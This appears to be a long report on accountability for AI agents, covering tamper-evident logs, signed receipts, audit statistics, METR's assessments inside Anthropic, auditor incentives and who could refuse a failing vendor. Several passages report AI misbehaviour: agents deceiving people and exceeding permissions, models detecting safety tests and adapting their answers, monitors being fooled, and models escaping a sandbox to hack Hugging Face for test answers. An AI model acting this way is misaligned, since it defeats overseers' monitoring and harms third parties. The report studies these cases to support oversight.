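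*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder run by the agent's operator. It groups events, for example 100 at a time, and publishes a hash of each group on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. This suits companies that end up in a dispute without having agreed on a neutral log beforehand. The operator cannot change a group after publishing its hash, but it decides what goes into the group.

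With Sello, a protocol that Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes, the service that the agent contacts writes the record:

1. The agent presents a signed authorisation token, which contains a public key belonging to the agent's owner.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request.
3. It writes a receipt, encrypts it with the owner's key and signs the result with its own.
4. It sends the receipt to a public log, where the owner can find it and decrypt it.

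If the furniture maker's bank used Sello, the vendor could not forge or alter a receipt, because it would not have the bank's signing key.

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) covers messages between organisations, such as a hospital, a laboratory and an insurer. Each message gets an evidence bundle, a file containing the sender's signature, proof that the message is in a log, and a witness's signature on the log's tree head. The bundle can also show that the sender had authority to act. A reviewer can check it years later without contacting any of the organisations. A receipt signed by the receiver is optional, and Alshammari and Bahsi stress that a log entry does not prove that the receiver got the message.

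Their tests also showed that valid evidence can be misused. An early version of the software accepted an insurance claim even after the testers swapped the laboratory result behind it for another genuine one from the same case. In the corrected version, each claim identifies the exact result it relies on, and the software rejected all 200 mismatched references. A purchasing agent would need the same protection, or someone could attach one invoice's approval to a different invoice.

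| Design | Who writes the record | Contents and location | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's PunkGo | A program on the user's computer | Actions as the agent reports them, in a local Merkle tree | Anyone to whom the user gives entries and proofs |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder | The agent's operator | Encrypted details in the operator's storage, hashes on a blockchain | Anyone to whom the operator gives an entry and its proof |
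| Figuera's Sello | The service the agent contacts | Encrypted receipts in a public log | The owner in full, others only the signature and the inclusion proof |
| Alshammari and Bahsi's bundles | The sender, the log and a witness, sometimes also the receiver | One file per message, kept for later review | A reviewer with the file and trusted copies of the public keys |

All four are prototypes, and their measured costs are low:

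| Design | Measured cost | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PunkGo | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action, about 400 actions per second | Scripted actions on a desktop computer |
| Flight recorder | 0.048 milliseconds and 512 bytes per event | Mostly synthetic events, plus 38 from real agent runs |
| Sello | 0.45 milliseconds to create a 467-byte receipt, 0.28 to verify it | A laptop with a simulated log, so no network delay |
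| Evidence bundles | Typically 4.6 to 6.9 kilobytes per message, 0.65 to 0.93 seconds to verify | 1,200 messages from invented healthcare cases |

Using the flight recorder also incurs blockchain fees. Bindschaedler and colleagues project fees of about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum's main network.

At these prices, cost would hardly matter to a company that pays 1,000 invoices a month. The tests provide less evidence about whether the designs would work between companies that distrust each other. In Alshammari and Bahsi's prototype, for example, the witness ran inside the same process as the log it was supposed to check.

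### One payment in a thousand

Suppose the invoice agent makes 1,000 payments in March. Payment 618 sends €4,200 to a fraudster, and the vendor wants to hide it:

1. Before sealing the March log, the vendor deletes the entry for payment 618 and renumbers the later entries, so that the log runs from 1 to 999.
2. It builds a Merkle tree from the 999 entries, then signs and publishes the root.
3. An auditor asks for an inclusion proof for every entry, and every proof leads to the signed root.
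4. In April the log grows, and a consistency proof shows that all the March entries are still there.

Every proof verifies, because payment 618 was never in the tree. The proofs can expose only deletions made after the vendor publishes the root.

Zhao proves that better cryptography cannot reveal an action that the vendor left out of its records. If an agent makes 999 proper payments and an improper one, and the vendor omits the improper one, its records are identical to those it would have if the agent had made only the 999 proper payments. No test of the records can tell the two cases apart.

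Now suppose the bank signs a receipt for each payment, stating the reference number, amount, recipient and time. The furniture maker has 1,000 receipts and 999 log entries. It matches them by reference number and finds a receipt for €4,200 with no entry. The vendor cannot plausibly say that the furniture maker invented the payment, because only the bank could have signed the receipt. Matching can also reveal an entry without a receipt, which may describe a payment that never happened.

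An ordinary bank statement would have shown the furniture maker the same gap. The signature helps the furniture maker convince someone else, such as an insurer, who can check the receipt with the bank's public key. Receipts could also cover actions that don't appear on a bank statement, such as changing a delivery address in a supplier's online shop.

A receipt shows that the payment happened, but not that anyone approved it. It may not even show that the agent was responsible. In Zhao's example, an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. Either the agent or a person using the same account may have sent the fourth. Sello's receipts reduce this doubt because they refer to the token that the agent presented.

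Receipts can also go missing. Figuera points out that a log operator could return only ten of 20 receipts, each with a valid proof. If the operator of the public log withheld the bank's receipt for payment 618, the furniture maker would have 999 receipts to compare with 999 entries. The furniture maker could guard against this by downloading the whole log or by having the bank send its receipts to several logs.

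Numbering the bank's receipts would also help, because the furniture maker would notice if 619 followed 617. A missing final receipt would leave no gap, so the bank should also sign the month's total. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a similar system for agents, with independent recorders at the points where an agent calls a model or a tool. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. This works only for actions that pass through a recorder.

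Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on programming agents. They kept a second log, outside the agent, of its messages to and from the model and the programs it ran. They then compared the two records using rules they had set in advance. The comparison detected 64 of the 66 alterations they had planted, and the check for invented entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a separate test, an AI model that saw only the agent's own record detected about half of the alterations, and a panel of human readers detected 37%.

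A second log adds little if the vendor controls both logs. Dai and colleagues therefore also retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the second log. If the furniture maker's vendor relies on another company's model, that company's records could serve as a similar check. They would show the model's payment requests, but only the bank could confirm which payments went through.

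### Refusing what nobody has logged

The main browsers refuse certificates without evidence of logging, so an attacker gains nothing there by leaving a false certificate out of the logs. A bank, however, carries out an agent's valid payment order whether or not the vendor has logged it, and the €4,200 may be gone before anyone compares the records.

An agent log would therefore need a rule that designated actions cannot take effect unless they are logged. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) sets out the same rule for its own records.

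Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studied Oathpost, which comes close to this. Oathpost is a checkpoint that decides whether an agent may use a tool. It stores each decision in a hash chain before returning it. If it cannot do so, it returns an error, and in the strict setting the tool does not run.

Shaw tested the system in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, crashing, freezing and disconnecting parts of it. The record contained every decision the agent's side received. Shaw also tested a weaker version, which could answer before the database had safely stored the decision. In that version, crashes erased seven decisions the agent's side had already received, but every hash chain still verified.

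The strict version handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer on a laptop, which is plenty for paying invoices. But a buyer would have to check the settings, because by default Oathpost lets a tool run when it gets no answer and only notes the gap. The record also lists decisions rather than completed actions. In 287 cases, Oathpost recorded a decision but the agent's side never got an answer.

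A vendor that holds the furniture maker's bank login could still send a payment without going through the checkpoint. The bank could prevent this by adopting the browsers' rule and rejecting any order from the agent that lacks an independent log operator's signed promise to record it.

Banks and online shops currently have little reason to do this work. Figuera says that no service issues Sello receipts and suggests making an agent's payment to a shop conditional on the shop issuing one. Regulation could also create demand. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, and the first of these duties will apply from December 2027. But Zhao notes that the act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

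Some actions involve no other party that could demand a receipt. If the agent copies the furniture maker's price list to another folder on the vendor's server, no bank or shop sees it. An agent that avoids every participating service produces no receipts, so its owner cannot tell it from an agent that did nothing. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recording software on attested hardware, which would make it harder to bypass, but they have not built this.

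### Private entries in a public log

A website shows its certificate to every visitor, so publishing it reveals little. But a log of paid invoices would reveal the furniture maker's suppliers, prices and perhaps its cash problems. The designs use several methods to keep these details private.

**Hashed commitments.** The log contains only a hash of each payment record. Outsiders can confirm that an entry existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but they cannot read the record itself. In a dispute, the furniture maker can give an auditor the record to check against the logged hash.

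A plain hash does not reliably hide data that is easy to guess. A payment of up to €5,000, for example, can be only one of 500,000 amounts in cents. A competitor who knew the payment's other details could hash every possible amount on a laptop within seconds and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this if the number stays secret.

With encrypted entries, the log contains the record itself in unreadable form. Anyone can check that the bank signed a Sello receipt and that the receipt is in the log, but only the furniture maker can read it. The decrypted receipt contains hashes of the request and response instead of their text, so the furniture maker also needs its own copies of both texts. If it loses its private key, all its past receipts become permanently unreadable.

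Selective disclosure lets an auditor read some entries without seeing the rest. The flight recorder encrypts each entry with a separate key. An auditor investigating three payments out of 1,000 receives three keys, decrypts those entries and checks them against the published hashes. The contents of the other 997 stay private. But the recorder derives the individual keys from a key for the whole group, so a court that obtained the group key could read every entry in the group.

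The auditor should choose which payments to open, because otherwise the vendor could offer only harmless ones. Even then, the auditor could not choose a payment that the vendor had left out.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric, which is also experimental, removes passwords and similar secrets from a record and adds a signed statement that it has done so. After its rules were fixed, it removed all 14 types of secret planted in a test and kept nine harmless lookalikes. But whoever holds the signing key could sign a false record, and no later check would detect it.

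Permanent logs can conflict with a person's legal right to have their data deleted. One answer is to destroy the encryption key and leave the unreadable entry in the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting a single event's key is not enough, because the recorder can derive it again from the group's key. They do not settle whether destroying the keys would satisfy European data protection law.

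Even when entries are encrypted, anyone who can read the log can see when they appear and how many there are. Each Sello receipt also openly shows which service signed it and includes a hash of the agent's token. Any service that has received the token can calculate the same hash and search the log for it. If the agent used one token everywhere, a timber supplier could see how often the agent contacted rival suppliers that also issued receipts. A separate token for each service would prevent this. Sello receipts are all about the same size, so their length reveals nothing about the request.

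The flight recorder publishes much less, but outsiders can still tell how busy the agent is because a new hash appears after every 100 events. If the invoice agent made 1,000 payments a month, a hash would appear about every three days, and the vendor could drop or change a payment unnoticed before the next one was published. Publishing once a day, regardless of the number of payments, would hide the volume and shorten that period to a day at most. At the projected fees, this would cost about seven cents a month.

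## Can outside auditors establish how an agent behaves?

The bank's receipts can show the furniture maker what its agent did in March, but not what the agent will do when a cleverer fraudster writes to it. An outside auditor, with more skill and better access than the furniture maker, could test the agent on behalf of all the vendor's customers.

Certificate auditors have clearer questions to answer than agent auditors do. An authority that signed a new certificate with SHA-1 in 2016 broke a written rule, and anyone who examined the certificate would agree. Whether an agent was right to pay €4,000 depends on the invoice, the purchase order and what the company's staff would have wanted. The same agent may handle a thousand typed invoices correctly and misread a handwritten one. An auditor has to judge the agent from a sample of situations, and two competent auditors could choose different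 samples and reach different verdicts.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, considers this an open technical problem. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system.

Vague claims make the auditor's job even harder. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies do not make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Her subject is the risk of humans losing control of AI, where the science is young, but the promise that the invoice agent will ignore fraudsters' instructions has some of the same vagueness.

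### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose an auditor gives the agent 3,000 invoices and it handles every one correctly. The agent could still have a fault that the test happened to miss. To find out how common such a fault could be, call the chance of failure on each invoice p. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

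(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If an agent processes 3,000 test invoices without a failure, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. An agent that fails once in a thousand invoices would still pass this test about one time in 20. Statisticians estimate this limit with the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure.

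The furniture maker has 1,000 invoices a month, so a 0.1% failure rate would mean one failure a month. If all the vendor's customers together give the agent ten million invoices, the clean test is compatible with up to 10,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take about three million clean trials. At a hypothetical ten cents each, those trials would cost $300,000, and a single failure among them would raise the limit by more than half.

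The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the auditor sends the same trick email 100 times with different amounts, and the agent either detects the trick every time or misses it every time, the 100 trials provide little more information than one.

The trials also have to resemble real use, including its rare cases. If only 30 of the 3,000 invoices were forged, the auditor has learned a lot about ordinary invoices but little about forgeries, because 30 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. Even a large sample of known forgeries may not help much, because a fraudster keeps trying emails until one works, rather than picking them at random, and then sends that one to every company that uses the agent.

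An audit result applies only to the agent the auditor tested. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same but its behaviour changes because someone has edited the system prompt, connected a new tool or relaxed a filter. They recommend that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Browsers similarly stop accepting a certificate once it expires.

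### Four levels of assurance

What an auditor can find also depends on what the company lets it see. Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes audits of the companies developing the most advanced AI. The proposal from Brundage and colleagues sets out four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how much it could have missed:

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
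|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months. The auditor queries several versions of the model and sees a few internal documents. | Obvious dangers, glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months. The auditor has partial access to the system's internals, reads internal records and interviews staff. | Negligence, selective reporting of good test results | Systems the company has not disclosed, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
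| 3, high | Years. The auditor has full access to the models and monitors them continuously. | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous. Several teams make unannounced inspections and check the hardware. | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

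The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level could be achieved immediately. They recommended it as a minimum for developers of advanced AI, and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The fourth level is modelled on the verification of arms control treaties, and they judged it infeasible at the time.

The step from level 1 to level 2 is probably the most important for a buyer. A level 1 auditor relies largely on the company's statements, as a WebTrust auditor partly relies on management's assertion. A level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. A level 2 audit could have caught a careless authority like TURKTRUST, but perhaps not WoSign.

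A small vendor could hardly afford even the first level for its invoice agent. An audit of the model's developer would be a poor substitute, for the same reason that the model's system card would be. At a conference in October, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, warned that evaluators who test only the model can miss the effect of the software around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that testing a complete agent is still expensive.

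### METR's work inside Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has obtained the most access. In early 2026 it assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have made such deployments hard to shut down.

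METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gave little weight to standard tests of a model's inclination to misbehave, or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. It relied more on real incidents, including some that companies had reported privately to METR, and on cheating METR had seen in its own tasks. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

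The terms of METR's work have changed considerably. For a review published on 20 October 2026, the reviewers saw only an internal version of Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses these terms and says that Anthropic removed nothing. Anthropic's comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions.

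The newer arrangement is much closer to a resident inspection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

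Also in October, METR set out its own approach to such assessments. It insists on the right to say whether a company has removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the removed material. The first major results came on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

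Readers of METR's notice can see that some evidence is missing and, from a table METR provides, roughly what kind. But they cannot judge that evidence for themselves, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Researchers who studied WoSign's certificates could publish the serial numbers and let anyone repeat the analysis. In METR's case, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only to the extent that METR is competent and independent.

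METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) offers some evidence that the review was independent. It agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could not veto that criticism.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank examiners working inside the banks they supervise. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, whereas METR is there by invitation. Passing METR's assessment would also be little evidence that a model would refuse to pay a forged invoice, because METR studies whether AI could escape human control or accelerate its own development.

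### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is closer to what the furniture maker needs because it applies to agents rather than to model developers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, which includes technical tests of the agent that assessors repeat every quarter.

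Testing the agent itself fills the main gap in SOC 2. Quarterly tests also suit frequently changing software better than an annual audit does. But a vendor that updates its agent every week would release about a dozen versions between tests.

The furniture maker should ask for more than the certificate. To estimate a failure rate, it needs to know how many trials the assessors ran, how many the agent failed and what the trials involved. A certificate that reports only a pass could rest on 50 trials or 50,000. It would also help to know whether the assessors gave the agent access to an email account and a payment system during the trials, since that access makes the furniture maker's agent dangerous.

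### The White House accord and the Illinois law

Most of these assessments are voluntary, but governments have begun to ask for them. On 29 September 2026, the White House released its Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promise to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. A committee of independent board members is supposed to oversee the findings and the company's response.

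Desai, who heads the audit firm Schellman, calls for more detail. She says the accord does not specify who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risk.

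Schellman's criticism is sound, even though the company sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from strict rules about who may carry them out. An audit requirement without standards for auditors encourages companies to look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an official "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation, an idea they take from the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

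Illinois has gone further than the accord by requiring audits by law. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the state's law, signed in July, is the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. The audits begin in 2028 and may cover the company behind the invoice agent's model, but probably not a small vendor that builds on it, so the furniture maker would benefit only indirectly.

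CDT's doubts concern audit requirements in general. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), published two weeks before the accord, it warns that a badly designed audit system could overlook the most important risks and "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI tools used in hiring. CDT says the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

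A narrow audit can do more harm than no audit if people mistake it for a broad one. A vendor whose agent had paid a forged invoice could cite a favourable report in its defence, even if the auditor had never looked at payments. Browser users made a similar mistake when they took the padlock, which indicates an encrypted connection, as a sign that the site itself was trustworthy. An auditor can reduce this risk by stating prominently what it did not examine.

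### When a model recognises a test

A certificate is the same file whoever examines it. An AI model, however, may notice that someone is testing it and behave differently.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI has also noticed that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

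The effect on an audit could be large. In the worst case, an agent suspects a test in 96% of the 3,000 trials and always behaves well when it does, so only the remaining 120 trials show how it normally behaves. The rule of three then puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 2.5% instead of 0.1%, or 250,000 failures in ten million invoices instead of 10,000. Running more trials of the same kind would be inefficient, because 24 of every 25 would not show the agent's normal behavior.

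The real effect is probably smaller. A model that considers whether it is being tested may conclude that it isn't, or may behave exactly as it otherwise would. If it considers this just as often with real customers, the test still represents real use. The 96% figure also comes from one model and from alignment tests, which often involve contrived situations. A test made up of ordinary invoices may be much harder to recognise. But an auditor who cannot rule out the worst case should not report the 0.1% limit without a warning.

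Auditors can make tests harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI advises software developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. The furniture maker has an advantage over a professional laboratory because it can replay last year's real invoices, mix in some forgeries and connect the agent to a copy of its payment system.

Another approach is to watch the agent at work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and use alongside fixed tests and attempts to provoke misbehaviour. Companies often have a second AI model check the agent's actions and written reasoning for signs of trouble.

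This kind of monitoring is getting harder too. In its early 2026 assessment, METR was fairly optimistic about it because the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening in the models AISI tested, some faster than they had expected. An auditor who relies on a model's written reasoning today may not be able to do so with its successor.

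A more robust method is to test the safeguards instead of the model. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. It believes current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. METR also reports that in a similar exercise in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

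Because a person takes the model's place, it does not matter whether the model can recognise a test. The furniture maker's auditor could do the same by logging in with the agent's credentials and ordering a payment of €6,000. If the bank or an independent checkpoint refuses the order, the €5,000 limit holds however the agent behaves. The auditor can therefore be more confident about what the agent is able to do than about what it is inclined to do.

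### Who pays the auditor?

Even a well-designed test is little use if the auditor has a reason to report a good result. In WebTrust and SOC 2 audits, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain polluting factories to have auditors measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

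Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of similar size. For two years, one group kept the old system and the other had new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards.
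- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, audit results were largely fictitious. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%, and many of their readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between factories.

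The auditors already knew how to measure pollution. Some worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the problem was the incentives rather than a few dishonest firms. This finding is the one that most plausibly applies to AI, because an auditor that depends on an AI vendor for its next contract is in the same position as the auditors under Gujarat's old system.

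Repeat checks may be harder to apply to agents. The engineers in Gujarat could return to a chimney, repeat the measurement and compare the two numbers. If two auditors test an agent and one finds twice as many failures, both may have been honest but chosen different invoices. Repeat checks would work best if the first auditor kept its test cases and the vendor kept the exact version of the agent, so that a second auditor could run the same trials.

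The experiment also tested the new rules together, so it cannot show how well any one would work alone. Paying AI auditors from a central fund might achieve little if nobody repeated their tests. Random assignment requires enough qualified auditors, and few organisations can examine the most advanced models. Developers would also resist letting a randomly chosen firm see their trade secrets. Gujarat's factories had a regulator that could act on the reports, whereas a SOC 2 report goes mainly to the vendor's customers and business partners.

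METR's case shows that independent funding solves only part of the problem. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should make it less dependent on any one company's money. But AI companies still give it access to their models and tokens to run them, and could provide less of either after a critical report. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for level 3 audits. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

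## Who could refuse an agent vendor that fails?

If an auditor finds that an agent pays forged invoices, somebody still has to stop it. The furniture maker can cancel its contract, but that doesn't protect the vendor's other customers, who may never hear about the fault.

Browser makers could protect all their users at once. A website can reach Chrome's users only through Chrome, so its owner cannot get around a refusal. They could also act fast. Mozilla finished blocking eMudhra's weak intermediates less than three hours after receiving the report. A refusal did little lasting damage to websites, because their owners could buy a nearly identical certificate from another authority.

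Several kinds of organisation have some of these advantages over agent vendors. The speeds below are rough estimates:

| Candidate | What it can stop | Likely speed | How a vendor could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large buyer | Its own use of the agent | Months | Sell to other buyers |
| Model supplier | Every agent built on its model | Days | Switch to another model |
| Cloud company | Agents on its servers, new sales in its marketplace | Days | Move to another host |
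| Tool registry | New installations of a tool or connector | Hours | Offer the tool elsewhere |
| Payment network | The agent's card payments | Hours or days | Pay by bank transfer |
| Web infrastructure company | Visits to the websites it protects | Hours | Disguise the agent as a person |
| Insurer | Nothing directly, but it can withdraw cover | The next renewal | Find another insurer or do without |
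| Regulator | Possibly all sales in its territory | Months or years | Leave the territory |

### The Pentagon's refusal of Claude

The US Department of Defense stopped using Anthropic's Claude in 2026 because of a dispute over contract terms, not a fault. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department wanted its AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

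On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase out existing uses, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further, announcing that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. If Hegseth's ban had held, Anthropic would have lost customers who had no complaint about Claude.

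Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that the law Hegseth seemed to be using covered only work on defence contracts. In March, a federal judge temporarily sided with the company. She said that the department was free to choose another supplier, and that the case was about whether the government broke the law "when it went further" (Good Morning America, 2026).

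The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a risk under a different statute, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The ruling concerned the use of Claude in the department's own information systems, including contractors' work on them.

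Even a buyer as large as the Pentagon could therefore refuse to use Claude itself, but faced a court challenge when it tried to stop others from using it. A private company can usually cancel without going to court, but it doesn't have to say why. If a supermarket chain drops the invoice vendor after a bad payment, the furniture maker will probably never find out.

### Suppliers of models, servers and tools

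A model supplier may be the most powerful private gatekeeper, because most agent vendors build on another company's model. It can also act quickly. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf, which makes programming agents, complained that it got less than five days' notice.

OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic did not want to supply a competitor. Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of harming anyone. A model supplier would be less eager to cut off a careless vendor that pays its bills. It also may not know the vendor is careless, since it sees the agent's requests to the model but not which payments went through.

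Cloud companies can switch off a customer's servers. Amazon did this to the social network Parler in January 2021, with about a day's notice, and Parler was offline for about a month until it found another host. Removing an agent from a cloud company's marketplace is much milder. It stops new sales there, but the furniture maker's agent would keep paying invoices.

Registries of tools and connectors have the same limitation. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that an unofficial connector for the email service Postmark was secretly sending an outside address a copy of every message an agent sent. The connector disappeared from npm, the public registry that distributed it, but copies already installed kept working. A browser checks a certificate at each new connection, so a refusal takes effect the next time someone visits the site. A registry would need a similar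 check each time an agent starts a tool.

### Payments, websites and insurance

Visa and Mastercard already register some agents, so they could refuse one vendor's agents without blocking the rest. The card industry also shares refusals through MATCH, a Mastercard list of merchants whose banks have dropped them. Other banks check the list before they accept a new merchant, and an entry normally lasts five years. A similar list of agent vendors would help solve the supermarket problem, because companies would learn about each other's bad experiences with a vendor.

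Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in standards. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he argues that people must be able to withdraw an agent's authority at any time. He also says American card companies forced the change from magnetic stripes to chips only after fraud losses had passed $16 billion by 2014. A payment network can act within hours, but it may wait years if it can tolerate the losses.

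The furniture maker's agent pays by bank transfer, so the card networks would never see its payments. The bank could cancel the agent's access the same afternoon. But the bank sees only its own customers, and a vendor with customers at 50 banks would lose access at only one.

Cloudflare has a wider view because it handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites. In August 2025 it accused the AI company Perplexity of disguising its software to collect pages from sites that had forbidden it. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised visits. Perplexity disputed the findings and said its software fetched pages because users had asked for them.

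Cloudflare's action is probably the closest existing match to a browser's refusal, since one company acted for many websites without waiting for a court. But Cloudflare was protecting the websites, and the furniture maker needs protection from its own agent. An agent that reads a forged email and orders a bank transfer may never visit a site that uses Cloudflare.

Insurers cannot block a vendor, but they can make its failures expensive, because many large customers buy only from insured suppliers. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that excludes every AI product gives vendors no reason to improve. Lower premiums for careful vendors would give them one, which is part of the idea behind AIUC-1, the agent standard from an insurance company. But insurers set prices from past claims, and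 agents do not have much of a claims history yet.

### Regulators after the Hugging Face hack

A regulator could in principle refuse a failed vendor as widely as a browser can refuse a certificate authority, because a law can bind every seller in a territory. California's response to a serious incident in 2026 suggests that a regulator's main weakness is slowness.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems and performed more than 17,000 actions within hours. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to test how well they could hack. The models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find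 the test's answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, before OpenAI had connected it to the test.

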